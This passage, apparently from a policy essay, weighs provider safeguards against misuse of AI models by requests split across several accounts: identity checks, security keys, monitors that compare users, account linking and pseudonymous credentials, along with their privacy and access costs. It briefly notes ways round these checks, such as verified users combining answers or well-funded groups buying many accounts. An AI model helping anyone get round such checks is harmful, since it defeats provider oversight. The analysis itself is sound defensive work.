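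An identity check makes it harder for one person to pose as many, and gives investigators someone to contact. The hardware key makes it harder to take over a trusted person's account. Neither reveals what a verified person intends, and several verified people could still combine their answers. The rule about authorized systems is clear, but requests usually lack the information needed to determine who owns the system. A provider could enforce the rule more reliably by letting the agent connect only to systems that customers have shown they control. That would limit the agent's actions, but not what people do elsewhere with its written answers.

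Linking accounts considerably reduces users' privacy. A monitor that compares users has to keep some of their conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm can lead a model or an employee to read an innocent person's messages alongside a stranger's. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Verifying identity adds a legal name to those records, so a leak would do more damage.

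A provider could also try to link accounts without asking for identification, by comparing writing style, interests and personal details, as researchers have done to match pseudonymous accounts to named people. Opening a new account for sensitive questions would then give users little privacy from the provider. The people most affected might include those asking about an illness or an abusive partner, who have good reasons to keep those questions separate and no connection to any attack.

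Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. To help against decomposition, the credential would still have to let the provider tell that two requests came from the same holder. A fixed pseudonym that works only at that provider could do this, and the provider would then see the person's request history without learning their name.

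Every added check also excludes some legitimate users. A volunteer who maintains free software may need a capable model to find vulnerabilities in the code but lack an accepted ID or the money for a subscription and a security key. A state-backed group like the one in the 2025 espionage campaign could probably afford many subscriptions and might also be able to obtain false documents.
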